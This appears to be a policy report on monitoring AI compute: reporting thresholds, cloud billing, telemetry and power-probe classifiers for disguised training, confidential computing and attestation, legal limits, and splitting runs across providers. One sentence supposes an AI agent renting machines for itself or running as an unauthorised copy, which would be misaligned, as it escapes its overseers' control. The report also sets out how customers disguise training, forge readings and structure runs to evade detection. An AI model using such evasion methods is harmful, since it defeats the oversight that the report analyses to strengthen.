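The rescinded US order required developers to report a training run at 10^26 FLOP. To reach that threshold in 90 days, a customer would need about 38,000 H100s running at 34% utilisation. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, so at that utilisation it performs about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days (7.776 million seconds). Heim and colleagues give a figure of around 60,000 H100s for the same period and utilisation. They do not state the speed they assumed per chip, but their figure implies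 about 630 trillion FLOP per second. The calculations below use 989 trillion.

| Speed per chip (trillion FLOP per second) | Utilisation | H100s needed for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 630 (implied by Heim and colleagues) | 34% | 60,000 |
| 989 (16-bit peak) | 34% | 38,000 |
| 1,979 (8-bit peak) | 34% | 19,000 |
| 989 (16-bit peak) | 100% | 13,000 |

A provider knows N and t from its invoices but has to guess P and U, because speed depends on the numerical precision the customer's software uses and utilisation depends on how well that software is written. The provider can still calculate an upper limit on the number of operations by assuming that every chip ran at full speed. A customer with fewer than 13,000 H100s for 90 days cannot have performed 10^26 operations on them at 16-bit precision. At 8-bit precision, the threshold is about 6,500 chips. The provider can rule out nearly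 all customers this way using only its billing records.

Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a regulatory threshold. At 16-bit precision and 34% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 83 million H100-hours. A warning at a tenth of that would also match the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of use as well as the total, because a customer could split a training run between providers.

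The provider needs readings from the hardware to measure utilisation instead of assuming it. Chips contain performance counters, which count events such as instructions executed. The provider can also measure how much data moves in and out of a chip's memory, or between chips. Some readings are easy to misinterpret. The "GPU utilisation" that Nvidia's standard tools report is the share of time in which the chip was doing anything, so a chip can show 100% while performing a third of the operations it is capable of. Power use is only a rough guide, because it does not rise in proportion to the work done.

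A regulator may not want to rely on such counters, because engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. Several researchers have proposed building tamper-resistant meters into future chips to count operations. One design would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. But Ansari cites an assessment that no working prototypes exist. He also cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had the meters.

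Electricity use offers a separate check on a provider that is its own customer. At 25 megawatts per 20,000 chips, 38,000 H100s draw about 48 megawatts before cooling. If a company declared only a quarter of those chips, its power use would be about four times what the declared chips need.

Accounting shows how much computing power a customer used in total, but not what the customer used it for. The same 38,000 chips could have run one large training job, a dozen smaller ones or a popular chatbot. If the customer ran several jobs, the total is only an upper limit on the computing power used for each one.

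### What training looks like from outside

Workload classification means inferring the type of job from outside signals. The crudest method is to look at what the customer ordered. A customer that rents tens of thousands of accelerators on a very fast network for three months is much more likely to be training a large model than one that rents eight.

More precise methods rely on differences in how the machines behave. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use its chips at a fairly constant rate, send data between them in regular patterns, and exchange little data with the internet. A chatbot, by contrast, receives questions and sends answers over the internet, and its load rises and falls with its users' daily routines.

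Training and inference also use a single chip differently. Inference needs only a forward pass, in which the model processes data and makes predictions. Each training step runs a forward pass on a batch of data, then a backward pass to calculate how each parameter contributed to the errors. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. The optimiser then adjusts the parameters. This mostly involves moving numbers in and out of memory, so the arithmetic units do less work and the chip's power use dips briefly before the next step.

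Early work suggested that classifiers could learn such patterns. In 2022, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published measurements from over 3,000 jobs on their Supercloud computer. Classifiers trained on this data reached 95% accuracy in distinguishing AI jobs across ten model architectures. However, nobody running these jobs was trying to evade detection. Heim and colleagues also point out that researchers in this field mostly produced the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and fewer hardware configurations than a commercial provider would handle. They think even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer.

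### Tests against disguised training

In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against customers who disguise their jobs. Two months later, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reported such a test. It used nine standard counters on Nvidia chips, read once a second. The counters cover processor and memory activity, the amount of memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent to and received from the rest of the computer. They contain no code, training data or model parameters. Reading them does not measurably slow the job, whereas an earlier method that used detailed profiling made jobs 13 to 54 times slower.

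The data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing or cryptocurrency mining. The researchers disguised 421 of the training runs. In each of five rounds, they invented new disguises to evade the current detector and then retrained it on them, ending with 20 families of disguise.

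The detector first classifies a job as AI or non-AI, and then classifies AI jobs as training or inference. The second classification is based on how the readings change over time, not on absolute levels of power and memory use. A simpler test of how much arithmetic a job does for each byte it moves would fail, because 101 of the 286 non-training configurations that Rahman and Tajdari checked fell within the range typical of training.

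| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| New runs on all nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy |
| Undisguised jobs of a type missing from the detector's training data | 97.6% accuracy |
| Disguises missing from its training data | 95.2% detected on average |
| The same, including disguises designed with knowledge of the detector's workings | 92.2% detected on average |
| Only the disguises designed with that knowledge | 43% to 87% detected |
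| Disguises spread over several GPUs, missing from its training data | At least 99.6% detected |
| Disguises included in its training data | 100% detected |

The headline figure of 98.2% is for new runs, but the detector had already been exposed to many of the same jobs in other runs. The figures for unfamiliar jobs and disguises are a better guide to how it would perform in practice, because customers will keep producing both. The perfect score on familiar disguises mainly shows that retraining works once someone has discovered the disguise. In the last round, disguises designed to evade the existing detector succeeded up to 94% of the time before the researchers retrained it.

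Those disguises depend on the customer having obtained and studied the detector. Rahman and Tajdari treat this as a disaster scenario, but it may be more likely than that suggests, because they have published their own classifier and a scheme used by many providers would be hard to keep secret. A provider could reduce the risk by regularly retraining its detector on its own data.

The detector stayed accurate on unfamiliar chips if it had been trained on a variety of others. When the researchers trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was right at least 99% of the time on undisguised jobs. Detectors trained on a single model did worse. Those trained on one data-centre chip and tested on another were still right more than 90% of the time, but those trained on consumer chips often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. Providers can avoid this by collecting training data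 from many chips. However, they would have to repeat the work for Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, because the tests covered only Nvidia hardware.

With only five seconds of readings, the detector was still 98.15% accurate, almost the same as with thirty. A provider could therefore classify jobs in elastic computing, where a machine may exist for only a few minutes. But it would learn only that the machine was training something during those seconds, not whether the machine was part of a much larger run.

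### How far the results reach

The largest machines in these tests had eight GPUs. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need nearly 5,000 times as many. The 1,404 runs averaged about five minutes of GPU time each and took about 117 GPU-hours in total, compared with 83 million in the accounting example. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to be easier to recognise because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly. Their near-perfect results with several GPUs fit that expectation, but nobody can be sure until someone tests a detector on a large cluster.

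The sample of harmless jobs also lacks the kinds that a commercial provider most needs tested, namely routine data processing and servers that answer many users at once, which is how companies run popular models. The false-alarm rate on a real provider's machines could therefore be higher or lower than in the tests.

The set of training runs also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from their scores. Developers of leading models now use this method heavily. Producing the answers is inference, so a detector may label most of the job as inference even when the customer isn't trying to evade detection. The EU's count also includes the generation of synthetic training data, which is inference too. A provider that counted only what its detector labelled as training would underestimate the total.

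The argument that training can't be hidden indefinitely is based on energy use. Rahman and Tajdari reason that training on a given number of tokens takes three times as many operations as inference on the same number, and that no software can remove the difference. This is true, but a provider doesn't know how many tokens a job has processed, and a chip that spends all day on inference can use as much energy as one that spends part of the day training. The energy constraint therefore makes training harder, but not impossible, to disguise.

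Finally, the readings have to be genuine. A customer that controls the software between the chip and the provider could send invented values, or replay values recorded during a permitted job. Ordinary cloud customers usually don't control that software, but a company that owns its data centre does. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their method would need tamper-resistant counters and signed readings in that case.

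### Measuring from outside the machine

An instrument on the power cable avoids the problem of forged readings. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second samples of undisguised workloads, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI jobs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Most of the useful information was at low frequencies, and accuracy hardly fell when they used only one reading in 256, so a cheaper instrument might be enough.

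Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded 680 samples of training disguised by four methods. They tested the classifier on each method after training it on the other three. It caught three of the methods at least 99% of the time and the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a rule that checks for the power dip during the parameter update raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%. They added this rule for a disguise they already knew, so the higher figure is weaker evidence about disguises not yet invented.

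Every training sample also contained at least one complete parameter update. A large training run may take longer than five seconds between updates, in which case the provider would need longer samples.

The probe suits a provider better than an outside inspector because a provider already physically controls the machines it rents out and could fit the probe when it installs them. A regulator checking an AI company's own data centre would need access to the building and probably a continuing presence there. All the measurements came from a single card, so it is unclear how much the signal varies between chips.

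*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) uses delays in computation and memory access as signs that a chip is busy, without relying on trusted counters or a probe. The paper presents these signs as statistical indicators that could supplement other evidence when both the computer and the chip may be under an adversary's control.

A customer that hides the type of its job generally has to rent more chip-hours to finish it, which makes the customer look larger in the provider's billing records, and the customer can't falsify those. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguises cut training speed by between 28% and 69%. If the same held for a run that normally takes 83 million chip-hours, the disguised version would take between 115 million and 270 million. At the September 2026 price of $3.28 per chip-hour, that would add between about $100 million and $600 million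 to the cost. The tests used small models on one chip, so the exact figures would differ for a run of this size.

### Why a good detector still raises mostly false alarms

Rahman and Tajdari's detector recognises 98.9% of training samples (its recall) and wrongly labels 3.06% of other samples as training (its false-positive rate). Whether these rates are good enough for a provider to use depends on how rare training is.

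Suppose a provider's machines run 100 training jobs and 100,000 other jobs in a month, and the provider classifies each job once. The detector flags 99 of the training jobs and 3,060 (3.06%) of the others, so only about one in 32 flagged jobs is a training job. If an employee spent an hour checking each flagged job, the false alarms would take about a year and a half of full-time work every month.

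In general, with T training jobs, J other jobs, recall r and false-positive rate f, the share of alarms that are right is

rT / (rT + fJ)

In the published tests, 97.4% of the alarms were correct. The detector is the same in both cases, but training produced more than half of the test data, while it accounts for about one in a thousand jobs here.

The most effective remedy is to reduce J before using the detector. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider first list the hardware configurations on which a customer could train a frontier model efficiently, then examine only the customers who rent them. Suppose the 100 training jobs in the example are all large enough to matter to a regulator. The next table shows the effect of filtering out smaller jobs.

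| Other jobs left after filtering by size | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (no filter) | 3,060 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 306 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 31 | 76% |
| 200 | 6 | 94% |

When the filter leaves 1,000 other jobs, the provider has about 130 alarms to investigate and still catches 99 of the 100 training jobs. The filter misses no large runs as long as the provider can tell which machines belong to the same job. It misses small training jobs, including fine-tuning of a narrow but dangerous model, so it suits rules about frontier training better than rules about particular abilities.

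The provider could also reduce false alarms by raising the probability at which the detector triggers an alarm. The user sets this threshold, and Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms than a provider that wants to keep its customers. To cut the false alarms in the unfiltered example to 100, the provider would need a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about a thirtieth of the published rate, and would miss more training as a result.

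A provider can classify a long job many times, which can make the result more or less accurate depending on how it combines the classifications. The published error rates are for 30-second samples, and a 50-minute job provides a hundred of them. If errors were independent, a provider that raised an alarm whenever any one sample looked like training would flag 96% of harmless jobs of that length, while waiting until most samples agreed would remove nearly all errors. But samples from the same job are likely to repeat the same mistake, so waiting for a majority would probably remove fewer errors than that.

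If all 100 training jobs used the disguise that worked best against the detector, the detector would flag about 43 of them, while still flagging as many harmless jobs as before.

For these reasons, Heim and colleagues propose combining classification with information from customers. The provider would verify the identity of customers who rent large configurations, ask them what they intend to run, and compare their answers with the classifier's output. If the two disagree, or the output is inconclusive, the provider would investigate further. A company that said it was running a chatbot but was flagged for training could then explain the discrepancy before anyone reported it. Heim and colleagues add that providers will have to keep updating their classifiers, because new algorithms and chips change what ordinary training looks like.

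### Recognising risky inference

A regulator may care more about what a customer is using a model for than whether the customer is running one. The training detectors do not show this. The slow profiling method mentioned earlier could distinguish families of inference jobs with 87% to 93% accuracy, but that does not reveal the customer's purpose, because the same model running on the same chips can write a school essay or a malicious program.

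What a provider can measure depends on who runs the model. A company that sells access to a ready-made model counts the tokens in each request, often including those the model uses for reasoning, and can trace requests to an account. Ansari classes both kinds of record as available today. A provider that rents out machines can measure only chip-hours, power and network traffic, because the customer's own software handles the requests. Ansari calls per-request energy monitoring speculative, since none of the large AI vendors surveyed offers it.

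Ansari also considers a method for models that are divided into parts called "experts" and use only some of them for each token. A log of which experts were active might show whether a deployment was mainly writing code or recalling facts. Ansari expects this to be feasible within two to three years but does not rate it as adequate against any of the adversaries examined. The log might also reveal far more than the type of task. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text from the choice of experts, so a regulator with such a log might hold something close to a transcript.

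The remaining option is to look for unusual amounts of inference. Goemans and colleagues doubt that this would be reliable on its own, but they think it could work in principle for tasks that are both open to misuse and much easier with a lot of computing power, such as searching software for security flaws.

A rough calculation supports their doubt. The AI Security Institute's cyber tests used up to 50 million tokens per task. At the speed assumed earlier for a model with 100 billion active parameters, one H100 produces about 1.8 million tokens an hour, so 50 million tokens take about 28 hours on one H100, or about 3.5 hours on a machine with eight. Thousands of customers rent that much computing power for ordinary purposes, and a security company checking its own software would leave the same traces as an attacker.

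Harmful use is also likely to be much rarer than training, which would make false alarms a bigger problem. If ten out of a million inference jobs were harmful, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones would raise about 10,000 false alarms. Filtering by size would help little, because harmful jobs need not be large.

Goemans and colleagues see more promise in combining signals. If an automatic content check flags something dangerous and the account's use of inference jumps at the same time, the provider might be justified in inspecting selected logs. It would not inspect them if the activity matched the known business of a verified customer, such as a security firm. For this to work, the provider must be able to check content, which normally means it runs the model. Goemans and colleagues note that nobody has yet examined the commercial, technical and legal feasibility of such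 monitoring in depth.

Providers may find it more practical to compare an account's usage with its own past than with that of other customers. If a small web business suddenly starts running inference on eight H100s around the clock, that warrants a call from its provider, whether the cause is a new product, a stolen password or an agent that has rented machines for itself. The method is weakest for large AI developers, whose use of inference routinely rises and falls by thousands of chips. In their accounts, only the developer's own records of what it meant to run could reveal unauthorised copies of a model.

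## Checking what a customer runs without reading its data

A provider cannot tell from its usage readings which model a customer is running, what data went into it, or whether the customer ran a required safety test. Heim and colleagues call checking such details "detailed workload verification". A provider could check most of them by reading the customer's code and data, but the large providers have promised not to do this, and their technology often prevents it.

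*Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025) compares what the three largest cloud providers promise about customer data. Amazon promises not to use customer content without consent, and to disclose it only when the law or a binding government order requires it. Microsoft says it denies its staff access by default and gives no government its encryption keys or a way to break its encryption. Google's terms are looser, since they let it process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services. All three also sell confidential computing, which keeps data unreadable to the provider even while a chip is processing it.

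### How confidential computing works

Ordinary encryption protects files in storage and on the network, but a program has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. On a normal rented machine, this leaves the model's weights and the users' questions readable in memory, where the provider's software, or a hacker who controls it, could copy them. Confidential computing keeps that memory encrypted. The hardware can also sign a statement of what software it is running, a process called attestation, which lets someone elsewhere check the machine before trusting it.

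*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes confidential computing on a server with Intel processors and eight Nvidia B200 chips. An AI company might rent such a server to run a model whose weights it wants to keep secret.

The provider starts a virtual machine in protected memory. The processor encrypts this memory with keys that the provider's software never receives, and it detects attempts to alter the contents. As the virtual machine's software loads, the processor calculates a measurement of it. The measurement is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number that changes if even one byte of the code changes. The GPUs start in their own confidential mode and encrypt whatever they exchange with the processor and each other.

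The company now acts as the verifier and asks the machine for a report, including a random number in the request so that nobody can answer with an old report. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, using a key that the company can trace to Intel. The GPUs sign theirs with keys traceable to Nvidia. The company checks the signatures and compares the measurement with that of the software it expects. If they match, it sends the machine the key that decrypts the weights. If the provider had substituted a modified operating system, the measurements would differ and the company would withhold the key.

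A match shows only that the software is the expected version. Someone still has to read the code to learn what that version does. A program that can load other programs later may also do things the measurement doesn't cover. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system that narrows this gap by extending attestation to the containers a machine may run and the commands that start them.

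### What a signed report can prove

A regulator can also be the verifier. Suppose it requires a developer to run a specific hacking test on a new model. The two agree on a test program and record its measurement. The developer loads the program and the encrypted weights into a protected machine. The program computes a fingerprint of the weights, runs the test and signs the score with a key created inside the machine. The attestation report ties that key to the program's measurement. The regulator receives the fingerprint, the score and the signatures, but never the weights.

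| Claim | Does the signed report prove it? |
|---|---|
| The agreed test program ran unaltered | Yes |
| It tested the weights with this fingerprint | Yes |
| The model got this score | Yes |
| The developer's public chatbot uses the same weights | Only with another report, from the machines that run the chatbot |
| The developer ran the test only once | Only if the program has to register each run with the regulator before it starts |
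| No other copy or stronger version of the model exists | No |

A developer could therefore test a weak model and keep a stronger one elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes similar certificates for a model's training history and outputs, and notes that they do not cover clusters the developer has not declared. Tamper-proof chips that block forbidden jobs could close this gap, but they face major technical obstacles.

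A cloud provider can use its billing records to check whether a customer has reported all its computing on the provider's machines. If a customer rents 10 million chip-hours and its signed reports account for 6 million, the provider can ask about the other 4 million.

Fingerprints also match only exact copies. Changing one parameter of a model changes its fingerprint, so a developer that updates its model every week needs a new test every week. A protected training program could record the fingerprint of each file it read to prove that a banned file was not among them, but a copy of that file with one word changed would go undetected.

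Commercial services already offer simpler proofs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in a protected virtual machine. Anyone can check its published policy, which lists the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. But in *Beyond Training*, Ansari surveys four AI vendors, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and finds none that offers attested inference through its ordinary model service. Ansari thinks they could offer it within two to three years if the law required it.

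### Hardware support and cost

Support for confidential computing on AI accelerators has improved quickly. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips. Two months later, Asad and Grunseid published tests of it on eight chips. Nvidia says its newer Vera Rubin system extends the protection across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The system was due to become available in the second half of 2026, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and Lambda are among the providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch — again*.

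Large training runs are harder to protect. On the B200 servers, confidential mode stops a GPU from sending data straight to the network card. The data must pass through the processors of the sending and receiving machines, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes per second. A run on 38,000 chips would need 4,750 eight-chip machines that exchange data constantly. Asad and Grunseid expect that a new standard for connecting devices will let GPUs send data directly to the network card in confidential mode, but the hardware they tested does not support it.

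The next table shows the overhead of confidential mode in 2026 tests. The last row comes from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), and the other rows come from Asad and Grunseid.

| Job | Hardware | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Inference with well-tuned software | One to eight B200s | About 1% to 3% less output |
| The same, with short answers (256 tokens) | Eight B200s | 14% less output |
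| Inference with standard software | One B200 | 35% to 39% penalty |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | Eight B200s | 13% more time |
| The same, 8-bit | Eight B200s | 24% more time |
| Inference with two fairly small models | One H100 in Google's cloud | 15% to 17% less output |

Wang and colleagues report drops of 17.7% and 21.1% for the two models in the last row, but they divide the loss by the slower speed in confidential mode. The table gives the loss as a share of normal speed.

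The chips calculate as fast as before, and nearly all the extra time goes on encrypted communication. Each command from the processor to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a test with about 181 commands per step, that made each step take 2.4 times as long, but bundling the commands into one cut the slowdown to 4%. Better software can therefore remove much of the slowdown in inference, but not the time spent encrypting data sent between GPUs, and training involves a lot of that traffic.

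The 83 million chip-hours of a 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $270 million at the September 2026 price for an H100. A 13% overhead would add $35 million, and traffic between machines would probably raise that overhead. Asad and Grunseid work for a company that specialises in confidential computing, so independent tests of their low inference figures would be useful.

### Known weaknesses

Neither team tested whether the protection withstands an attack, and Wang and colleagues had Secure Boot, a security feature, switched off. Ansari lists general reasons for caution. An attacker can sometimes infer secrets from a chip's power use or timing. Researchers repeatedly broke SGX, an older Intel design. Manufacturers also build some encryption methods into the hardware, so if one proves weak, the owner has to replace the chip. Ansari concludes that attestation of AI jobs still needs research and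 development before regulators can rely on it.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that the field has no common standard for checking reports from different manufacturers, that most work has focused on inference, and that there is a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says oversight through such hardware is workable now for smaller models, but not yet for frontier ones.

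Signed reports, like usage readings, are easier to trust when they come from rented machines, because the customer has no physical access to the chip and the provider usually has little reason to forge a customer's report. An AI company that owns its data centre has physical access to the chips and a motive to forge their reports.

### Protection from thieves and from oversight

Providers already protect their customers' models from theft. One provider's guards, network defences and security staff serve every AI company that rents from it, and few of those companies could afford the same protection on their own. But attackers have still broken into providers. In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged that existing measures would almost certainly not stop state-backed hackers. They suggest stricter security standards for providers that can host frontier training, and point to FedRAMP, a US government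 programme whose security requirements rise with the sensitivity of the data.

Confidential computing helps protect against a dishonest employee of the provider or a hacker who has taken over the provider's software. It does little against a thief who steals the customer's credentials or finds a flaw in the customer's program, because that program works with decrypted weights. A state that can get an agent into the data centre could also try physical attacks on the chips. The technology makes theft harder, but it is not a strong reason to revise the 2024 judgement about state attackers.

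The same encryption also protects an unauthorised copy of an AI system running on rented machines, or a customer training a forbidden model. Nvidia's confidential mode disables detailed profiling and some precise timing tools because they could leak protected data. The provider keeps its billing records and can still measure power and network traffic from outside. But if a court orders the provider to hand over the customer's code, it may have only encrypted data to give, and investigators would have to seek the code from the customer.

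*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* offers a compromise for ready-made AI services, in which a protected service can send its provider an investigation report only after declaring the report to the user. In a test, the user and the provider could retrieve identical text of the report, which did not repeat the secret it concerned. This works when the provider chooses the software, but a customer that rents bare machines would have no reason to install such a reporting system unless someone required it.

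### The constitutional objection in the United States

A government could instead order providers to read their customers' data. Lu, then a law student, argues in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* that this could violate two amendments to the US Constitution.

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government but not by private companies, so a court would ask whether a provider that inspects a customer's job is acting for itself or for the state. Lu draws on cases about child sexual abuse material, which federal law obliges online companies to report when they find it, but not to look for. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it chose to scan files. By analogy, providers could probably report dangerous training runs they already know about. The analogy would not cover a duty to open encrypted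 data, because providers do not do this for their own purposes and have designed their services to prevent it.

For the Fourth Amendment to apply, the customer would also need a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu compares encryption to a locked briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that it is more like writing in a foreign language, which the amendment has not traditionally protected. No court has settled the question for cloud data, but the Supreme Court has since given digital records more protection, for instance by requiring a warrant to search an arrested person's phone.

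Usage records have much weaker protection. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that the numbers a person dials are not private, because the caller gives them to the telephone company, which records them for business reasons. Lu expects courts to treat chip-hours and usage logs the same way.

Workload classifiers fall between the two. If software flags a job and no employee has examined it, the government may need a warrant to open the data behind the alarm. Appeals courts have disagreed on whether it does in the abuse-material cases. In *Miller*, the court sided with the government partly because Google's flagging system was reliable. A training detector whose alarms are right one time in 32, as in the earlier example without a size filter, would give the government a much weaker case.

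The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, but courts let the government require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the burden is reasonable. A count of chip-hours would easily qualify. A 2024 draft rule from the US Commerce Department would have required an assessment of whether a customer's model could help malicious hackers. That assessment depends on the provider's judgement, so it might not qualify.

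Lu goes further and argues that forcing a provider to write code that breaks its own encryption would be compelled speech. Apple made this argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking a dead attacker's phone, but the FBI unlocked it another way and the court never ruled on the argument. Critics reply that such code performs a function and expresses nothing. The compelled speech argument is the least certain part of Lu's case. The Fourth Amendment objection is stronger, but it applies mainly to inspection without a warrant.

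### Data protection in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about living people. Heim and colleagues point out that it typically places fewer limits on information about companies, so recording an AI company's chip-hours raises few legal problems. Training data and chatbot conversations raise more because they often contain personal details. Anyone who processes those details needs a legal basis and may use only what the stated purpose requires. A provider that read a customer's chat logs to find out which model was running would be handling many people's private messages when a fingerprint could identify the model.

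### When proof becomes a condition of service

To address these conflicts, Lu proposes limiting reporting to objective usage records and using technologies that reveal only whether a customer has complied. Lu concedes that the scheme becomes less useful as the regulator receives less information. Usage records can't identify a model or confirm a test, so the signed proofs would have to do both. But a customer with something to hide will not supply them as long as they are voluntary.

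A law could forbid providers to rent more than 10,000 connected accelerators to any developer that had not supplied a signed report of a required test. The provider would only check signatures, and nobody would have to break encryption, so the law would avoid the most serious constitutional objection, which is to compelled decryption.

The argument that usage records are safe would not cover these reports, though, because a provider already keeps usage records for billing, while the signed report would exist only because the law required it and would reveal something the customer had kept encrypted. The government might argue that the customer consented by accepting the provider's terms, but US courts are divided on that argument. In *United States v. Bohannon*, a court held that a user had consented to Microsoft's scanning by accepting its terms. In *United States v. Warshak*, an appeals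 court found that an internet provider's right of access did not end its customers' expectation of privacy in their emails. A third court accepted consent only where the terms clearly warned that the company would help the police.

Clear terms would therefore help, but they would not let customers choose freely. If every provider had to impose the same condition, a developer that refused would have to build its own data centre. Lu similarly argues that handing data to cloud companies becomes less voluntary as everyone comes to depend on them. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, so where a proof involved personal data, an EU regulator would do better to rely on a legal duty than on the customer's agreement.

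Putting the duty on the developer would be safer. The law would require developers to run the test and report the result, much as the rescinded US order required them to report safety test results. Attestation would support the developer's claim, and the provider would check only that a valid report existed. A requirement to report a test score would probably survive a First Amendment challenge because a score is factual enough, but a requirement to declare a model safe might not. The law would also have to specify which facts developers must report. Otherwise a regulator could go from requiring one score to requiring a full list of training files, and the proofs would gradually reveal much of what the encryption was meant to protect.

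Customers also have to be able to meet the condition. A test of a finished model can run on a single protected server or rack, so a provider could reasonably ask for one soon. Proof of how a developer trained a frontier model would have to cover thousands of machines, and no published test has shown confidential computing working at that scale. A law that required such proof now could effectively ban the training.

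## Computing split across accounts, providers and countries

If a law set conditions for renting more than 10,000 connected accelerators, a developer could avoid those conditions by renting 9,500 from each of four providers. Policy researchers call this "structuring", which means splitting activity across accounts or providers so that each part stays below a threshold.

The term "structuring" comes from banking. US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, so people with money to hide sometimes make several smaller deposits. Splitting deposits to avoid a report is a crime, even if the money was earned legally. Banks also have to report suspicious patterns among smaller transactions, and all the reports go to one government agency that can combine them. A compute threshold that each provider applies alone includes no reporting of suspicious patterns below the threshold and no agency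 to combine reports. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) draws the comparison with banking and argues that providers could probably detect structuring if they shared information.

### One training run at four providers

Suppose providers must report any customer that uses 10^26 FLOP, and a developer wants to train a model of that size in 90 days without being reported. At 34% utilisation, the developer needs about 38,000 H100s. It could rent all of them from one provider for three weeks and then move to the next, or rent a quarter of them from each of four providers for all 90 days.

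| | One provider after another | All four at once |
|---|---|---|
| H100s at each provider | 38,000 | 9,500 |
| Time at each provider | 22.5 days | 90 days |
| Total at each provider | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Rate at each provider | 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP per second | 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second |
| Daily bill at each provider | $3 million | $750,000 |
| Data sent between providers | The partly trained model, at each move | Updates throughout the run |

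Either way, each provider supplies only a quarter of the threshold, so it has nothing to report. But each can see how fast the customer is using compute. Suppose the customer told all four that it was a start-up running a customer-service chatbot. At ten copies of a model per chip, as in the earlier estimate, 9,500 chips could handle 95,000 conversations at once, day and night. A provider that knew the start-up had only a few thousand users would have good reason to ask questions.

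The same order from OpenAI would not look unusual, because 9,500 H100s is about half a percent of its estimated computing power at the end of 2025. Checking the rate of use against the stated purpose therefore works best on customers that seem too small for their orders. For the largest developers, someone has to add up the computing power they use across accounts, providers and countries.

### When providers could detect structuring

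Seferis and Fist propose that each provider compare every workload with three limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the network between machines. A workload above all three counts as training, and one above only one or two counts as potentially training. The providers, or a central body that receives their reports, then combine each customer's flagged workloads. They add up jobs that run one after another, as well as simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data. If the combined total or rate is too high, an inspector investigates the customer.

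For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging workloads of 10^24 FLOP or more, so that small parts of a large run still show up. They would set the rate limit low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years. They reason that the rest of the field would have overtaken the developer by then. Spreading 10^26 FLOP over three years takes about 3,100 H100s, so each provider in the example would see at least three times the permitted rate.

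To reach this conclusion, Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training and that the developer wants to finish within about 18 months. They also assume that these providers record hardware use and network traffic, know who their customers are, and share information about large workloads. Providers already do most of the recording, but Seferis and Fist acknowledge that information sharing is only partly in place and that the main obstacle is political.

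The assumption about the number of providers is the weakest, because a company that can't host a whole run can still host part of it. Sarı's index of rental prices covers 75 providers. If a developer divided the run among 13 of them, each part would be below the rate limit but still large enough to flag. The run would then be detected only if someone combined the providers' reports.

Each provider also has to recognise training on its own machines. Seferis and Fist argue that customers can disguise a job only by adding activity, which doesn't reduce the computing power the job needs, so crude limits will still catch it. But those limits also catch large chatbots, so someone has to distinguish them from training. Rahman and Tajdari warn that the whole defence against structuring fails if customers can hide training from their own provider. In their tests, the hardest disguises often succeeded.

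### Resellers, marketplaces and private hardware

Even a single provider may be unable to add up one user's consumption. If the developer in the example rented through four resellers that all bought their capacity from the same provider, that provider would own every chip but would bill four different customers. Conversely, a reseller that rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days and divides them among 40 small companies looks to the provider like one customer using 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

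The provider has the hardware readings but doesn't know where one user's job ends and another's begins, and the reseller, which knows who the users are, may have no access to those readings.

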